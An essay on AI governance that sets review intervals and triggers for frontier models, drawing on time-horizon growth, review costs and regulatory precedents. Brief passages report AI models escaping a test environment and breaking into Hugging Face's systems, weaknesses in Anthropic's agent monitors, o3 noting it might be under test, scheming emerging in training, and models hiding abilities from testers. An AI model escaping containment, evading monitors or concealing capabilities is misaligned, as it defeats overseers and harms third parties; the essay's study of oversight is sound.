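If a developer has a capability threshold on the same scale as the measure, it can set *k* to the factor by which the measure may still rise before reaching that threshold. The interval then shortens as the models approach the threshold. With *d* = 4 and *L* = 3, it falls to zero when *k* is about 1.7. Inside that margin, the developer's next model could cross the threshold before a review started today is finished, so the developer should start strengthening its safeguards without waiting for the result. Some frameworks have no such margin. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety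 Frameworks* (2025) criticizes one developer for promising to repeat its assessments at preset thresholds without mentioning a safety margin or a forecast.

Expert forecasts can go out of date faster than any of these intervals. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra guessed that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. By 5 March, METR had measured a new model at about 12 hours, compared with about five hours for a model released two and a half months earlier. Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the forecast already seemed "much too conservative." The new measurement was uncertain, however, with a plausible range of 5.3 to 66 hours.

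### Why a time horizon does not measure danger

A 4,096-fold increase in time horizon does not mean a 4,096-fold increase in danger. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can check the answers. A model could double its horizon without getting any better at helping someone grow a virus, or a new laboratory tool could make it more dangerous without changing its horizon. Harm also depends on who can use the model and how well the targets can defend themselves.

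Even as a measure of ability, the scale is uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that the step from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for the systems than the step from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues more broadly that, unlike temperature scales, no existing measure of AI ability has units of equal size. A tolerance of *k* = 4 may therefore be strict at one point on the scale and lax at another.

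AI performance on long tasks is also hard to measure. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. In November, its researchers added longer and more open-ended tasks in an update whose title says the relevant abilities "are getting harder to measure" (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). In one task, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* likewise finds the recent acceleration mostly in programming and mathematics, and cautions that it may not extend to work that is harder to check.

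Horizons for real work can be far shorter than those extrapolated from METR's data. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the two, using figures that OpenAI and Google published about work inside the companies. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Naam concludes that the charts badly overstate what AI can do. This is a strong objection to using a horizon to forecast automation, but a weaker one to using its growth rate to schedule the next review.

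The growth rate is also more robust than the time horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied the treatment of uncertain human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent, while a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The formula uses only the doubling time. A regulator could reasonably use METR's faster estimates to decide how soon to review again, since an error would lead to an unnecessary review, but those estimates would be poor grounds for banning a model.

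A measure closer to the harm would be better still. If researchers repeated the same biology uplift trial with several generations of models, they could put the growth in novices' success into the formula. So far they have too few comparable trials to do that.

### What another review costs

The staleness limit takes no account of expense. Suppose a review costs *c*, and the expected loss per month from relying on an old assessment rises by *h* for each month of its age. With a review every *T* months, the average monthly cost of reviewing is *c/T*. The age of the assessment climbs from zero to *T*, so it averages *T/2*, and the average monthly loss is *hT/2*. The total is

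c/T + hT/2

and it is lowest where the two parts are equal, at T = √(2c/h).

In an example with invented numbers, a review costs $800,000, including the developer's staff time, and the expected monthly loss rises by $100,000 for each month since the last review. The best interval is √(1,600,000/100,000), or four months.

| Interval | Reviews, per month | Expected loss, per month | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
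| 2 months | $400,000 | $100,000 | $500,000 |
| 4 months | $200,000 | $200,000 | $400,000 |
| 6 months | $133,000 | $300,000 | $433,000 |
| 12 months | $67,000 | $600,000 | $667,000 |

The total changes little near the minimum, which helps because nobody can estimate *h* well. If the true value were four times as high, the best interval would be two months, but a company that kept reviewing every four months would have a total only 25 percent above the minimum. Larger errors in the interval raise the total much more. In the original example, it is two-thirds higher with annual reviews than with reviews every four months.

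The calculation so far treats a review as instantaneous. If it takes *L* months, every assessment is *L* months older throughout its use, which adds *hL* to the monthly loss, or $300,000 when *L* is 3. The best interval stays the same. Shortening the review by one month would save $100,000 a month, three times as much as moving from a six-month interval to the ideal one. Finding out why reviews take so long may therefore be more useful than debating whether to hold them quarterly or half-yearly.

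Two of the assumptions make the interval too long. The loss may grow faster than in a straight line, particularly if capability is doubling, and a straight line then understates the damage from long intervals. A review also reduces the loss only if somebody acts on it. For a catastrophe such as an engineered pandemic, *h* is the product of a tiny probability and an enormous loss. Two analysts could reasonably disagree about it by a factor of a thousand, which would change the interval by a factor of about 32. It is then safer to set the interval from the staleness limit and use the cost formula only to check that the result is affordable.

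### Dates and triggers

A scheduled review happens whether or not anyone notices a change, but a model can change the day after the reviewers leave. A triggered review responds to the change itself, but someone has to detect and report it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) points out that outside evaluators depend on the developer to tell them when a triggering event has happened. The paper also discusses unannounced visits, whose timing the evaluators would choose.

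Two recent reviews show what reviewers can find with and without an incident to prompt them. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several weaknesses the company had not known about. No incident had prompted the work. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI after its internal models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The reviewers could not query the model involved, and they had so much material to examine that they delegated much of the analysis to unreliable AI agents. The second review addressed a more urgent question than the first, but it took place only after another company had been harmed.

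Six kinds of event make usable triggers. The rules in this table are suggestions:

| Trigger | A workable rule | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | A training run will use twice the computing power of the last model reviewed | Better algorithms can raise ability without more computing |
| Test results | A quick test comes within a set margin of a capability threshold | Testers may fail to bring out an ability, or the model may hide it |
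| New tools | Staff connect the model to laboratory equipment, biological design software or the open internet | Users can add tools without telling the developer |
| Wider access | A new class of users gets the model, or users may train it further | Many small extensions can each look minor |
| Release of weights | The developer proposes to publish them | A review afterwards comes too late |
| Incidents | A serious incident or near miss occurs, at this developer or another | It depends on prompt reporting, and harm may already have happened |

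The level at which each trigger is set matters as much as the list of triggers. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that training compute grows four- to fivefold a year and that major models appear about every 110 days. A trigger set at four times the previous training compute would therefore prompt a review only about once a year, while one set at double would prompt a review every five or six months, close to the limit calculated above. Requiring a full review of every major release would lead to even more frequent reviews. The schedule would then matter mainly when there were few major releases, or when a developer kept its strongest models for internal use.

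Different parts of a company's safeguards also need different review intervals. Gomez and colleagues judge that assurance about a model's abilities goes out of date fastest, followed by assurance about security and monitoring systems, and then assurance about who makes decisions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) also recommends matching intervals to how quickly each kind of assurance goes out of date. It recommends that every certificate state the model version, safety settings and form of release it covers, and define the changes that would require a new evaluation. That definition has to exist before a launch, because a company in the middle of one has an incentive to call a change minor.

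A full review should be due on a fixed date or after a trigger, whichever comes first, and a full triggered review should restart the interval. A narrow review, such as a check on a single new tool, should not restart it, because a company could then put off the full review indefinitely with a series of small ones. Charnock and colleagues would go further and keep evaluators inside the company continuously, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. They regard periodic reviews with triggered follow-ups as an interim arrangement. Continuous access should shorten each investigation, since the evaluators would already know the systems, but someone would still have to set dates for the public reports and for decisions.

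### Planned adaptation

Other regulators have tried to build revision into their rules from the start. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, use "planned adaptation" for programmes that commit in advance to re-evaluating an existing policy from scratch and systematically gather new facts for that re-evaluation. They searched 32 American federal initiatives and found five examples, covering air pollution, aviation safety, drug safety, and nutrition standards for people and for animals.

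Six of the rejected cases were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and McCray and colleagues could not confirm that any agency had kept them. Some agencies changed rules without gathering evidence about their effects, while others gathered evidence and did nothing with it. The highway safety agency, for instance, produced a series of studies of its past rules, but its staff knew of no one who had used them to adjust a rule.

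Air pollution standards are the most complete success of periodic review. Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review them every five years. The agency has often been late, and some reviews began only after lawsuits, but it completed them for six major pollutants, tightening some standards and relaxing others. For airborne particles, Congress also paid for a ten-year research programme to inform the coming reviews. The results changed what the agency regulated. As evidence accumulated that smaller particles do more harm, it moved from visible soot to particles under 10 micrometres across, and then added limits on those under 2.5. The fixed review dates encouraged this research because scientists and funders knew when the agency would need the results.

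Aviation safety relies on triggers instead. The National Transportation Safety Board keeps investigators ready to go to any civil air accident, and it also studies near misses. Congress made it fully independent in 1975, after cargo doors failed in flight on DC-10 airliners and critics accused the manufacturer, the regulator and the White House of resisting the board's advice. By 2010 the board had issued more than 10,000 recommendations across all forms of transport, and the responsible authorities had carried out over 80 percent of them.

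In all five programmes, the people who assess the evidence work apart from those who decide whether to change the rule. METR's work at Anthropic partly follows this structure, but the company being assessed can still redact the evidence, which the air-crash board would not accept from an aircraft maker. Reviews also depend on funding. Experts used to revise American nutrition standards about every five years, until their regular funding ended and they had to find sponsors for each review.

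The survey shows that planned adaptation is feasible but not that it produces better rules on average, because McCray and colleagues searched for working examples and had no comparison group. They also found that outsiders, usually Congress, had imposed the arrangement on agencies that preferred stability. The agencies worried about appearing to flip-flop and about asking firms to obey a rule that might soon change. The idea has kept its supporters, and the International Risk Governance Council's *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation Conference Report* (2018) records a 2016 meeting that considered it for self-driving cars, synthetic biology and precision medicine. The preference for stability is a weaker argument in the case of AI than it was for nutrition labels, because AI itself will keep changing.

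### Permissions that expire

The six unkept promises carried no consequence for missing the date. A sunset clause adds one by making a law or permission expire on a set date.

Expiry dates have a mixed record. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 put one on sixteen surveillance powers, partly so that Congress would examine how the government had used them. The date did force a debate and some new limits, but in 2006 Congress made fourteen of the powers permanent, which removed most of the deadlines for later reviews. In July 2023, Congress let the legal authority lapse for a programme that protected high-risk chemical plants against terrorism, although the House had voted almost unanimously to extend it. Officials lost the power to enforce the security rules, even though no review had found the rules unnecessary.

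A few cases can't establish how often sunset clauses work, but the chemical programme supports the worry that if a safeguard such as the select agent list has an expiry date, people who find it a burden need only wait for it to lapse. When a permission has an expiry date, the people who want it have to press for renewal. An AI developer's approval to offer a model should therefore expire, while its duty to secure the weights and report incidents should continue until someone deliberately ends it.

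### A calendar for one model

The following proposal applies these ideas to a hypothetical closed model that trains for three months and is released to the public three months later. The interval between full reviews is five months, and each review takes three months. Month 0 is the start of training.

| When | Decision or check | Owner | Evidence | If nobody decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month −1 | Whether to start training | Chief executive, advised by the head of safety | Planned computing power and data, tests of the previous model, a forecast of new abilities | Training does not start |
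| Months 0 to 3, every two weeks | Whether to continue training | Head of safety | Quick tests of saved versions of the model | Training pauses at the next saved version |
| Month 3 | Whether staff may use the model | Head of security | Tests of containment, monitoring and the model's permissions | Only the testers have access |
| Months 3 to 6 | First full review | Outside evaluators | Tests of dangerous abilities and safeguards, internal logs, staff interviews | The model stays internal |
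| Month 6 | Whether to offer public access through the company's servers | Chief executive, with a board veto | The full review and a tested plan for withdrawing access | The model stays internal |
| Month 7 | First check after release | Head of misuse monitoring | Blocked accounts, incidents, new ways around the safeguards | Access cannot widen |
| Months 8 to 11 | Second full review | Outside evaluators | Repeated tests with current tools, and real patterns of use | Approval expires at the end of month 11, and only vetted customers keep access |
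| Month 12 at the earliest | Whether to publish the weights | Board, after notice to the government | Tests after hostile retraining, and the state of outside defences | The weights stay private |
| Every five months after the weights are public | What users have added to the model | Government testing institute | Modified versions, misuse reports, progress on defences | Warnings and funding for defences continue |

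When the results of the second review arrive in month 11, the evidence from the first is eight months old. With a four-month doubling time, that allows two doublings, which exactly reaches the fourfold limit. Any trigger from the earlier table brings the next review forward, and the change that set off the trigger is on hold until that review's results arrive.

Checks during training can catch problems that tests of the finished model might miss. Charnock and colleagues cite an analysis of OpenAI's o3 in which the model's written reasoning mentioned that it might be under test in 2 percent of cases at the start of one training stage and over 20 percent by the end. Scheming behaviour can also appear in the middle of training and leave no visible trace in the final version. The checks can run alongside training, so they need not delay it unless they find something.

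The expiry in month 11 will be the most contested entry, because late evaluators could delay a company and customers could lose a model they rely on through no fault of their own. The board should be able to grant one 30-day extension, with a published reason. Without an expiry or a similar consequence, the second review would be easy to postpone, for the same reasons that the select agent list was years late.

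### Review fatigue

People who face constant reviews start to treat them as paperwork. Gomez and colleagues warn that frequent audits burden the development and safety teams, and Anthropic lengthened its own testing interval partly for this reason. False alarms add to the burden. If each of the six triggers had an independent 10 percent chance of going off needlessly in a given month, the company would get about seven false alarms a year. If each led to a three-month review, the evaluators would face about 21 months of reviews every year and could not keep up.

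The remedy is to make most checks small. METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure a model's time horizon, while its assessment at Anthropic took almost three months. A safety officer could spend two days deciding whether a trigger was real, order a quick test if it seemed real, and call for a full review only if the result came near a threshold. The cost formula also supports small checks, since the best interval between checks is half as long when each check costs a quarter as much. But the two-day decision needs a written record, because someone tired of alarms will be tempted to dismiss them all.

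### Standards that slip

Reviewers tend to compare a model with the one they approved last time. If they accept each new model because it is at most 1.5 times as capable as its predecessor, six approvals allow an elevenfold increase (1.5⁶) that nobody considered as a whole. Frequent reviews can make this worse, since each step looks smaller.

It helps to keep a fixed baseline, like the internet-only group in an uplift trial, and to re-score old models whenever the tests change. When METR enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026, it re-measured 14 earlier models. Its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent, and those for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent. Someone who compared a new model's score on the new tasks with an old model's score on the old ones could have mistaken a change in the test for a change in the technology.

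It is sometimes right to loosen standards, as the NIH did with its guidelines on genetic engineering. A developer that wants to relax a threshold should have to publish its evidence for the change and apply the new threshold only to models it has not yet begun to train. It could then correct a badly drafted rule, but could not relax a rule to release a model that would otherwise fail it.

### Weights that nobody can recall

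Periodic review depends on the developer being able to act on the result, which it can't do once a model's weights are public. Even a restricted release may be permanent. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) notes that Meta's Llama model leaked online a week after the company made it available to researchers on request. Sharing weights with selected outsiders therefore deserves nearly the same scrutiny as publishing them.

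The interval formula doesn't help with this decision, because the assessment has to hold for as long as anyone keeps a copy of the model. Reviewers have to allow for later improvements before release. If they expect further training and new tools to double what users can get out of the model, it should score below half the threshold on the day of release. They also have to test the model without its safeguards, since some users will remove them.

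Supporters of open weights reply that delay has drawbacks too. Outside researchers can study an open model more freely, small companies can build on it, and power over the technology is less concentrated. If an equally capable model is already free to download, holding back a second one prevents little harm. This is a good reason to compare a proposed release with what is already public, provided reviewers also keep the fixed baseline. Without that baseline, each open model will be used to justify releasing the next.

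Reviews after the release can still be useful, but their results have to go to different people. Bernardi and colleagues recommend repeatedly assessing the risk, responding to it and measuring the effect of the response. The responses they recommend make misuse harder, protect the targets or limit the damage. If testers find that a published model has become good at breaking into a common kind of software, they can tell the firms that maintain the software and the hospitals and utilities that run it. They can also advise the developer to keep its next model's weights private until those organizations have repaired their systems.
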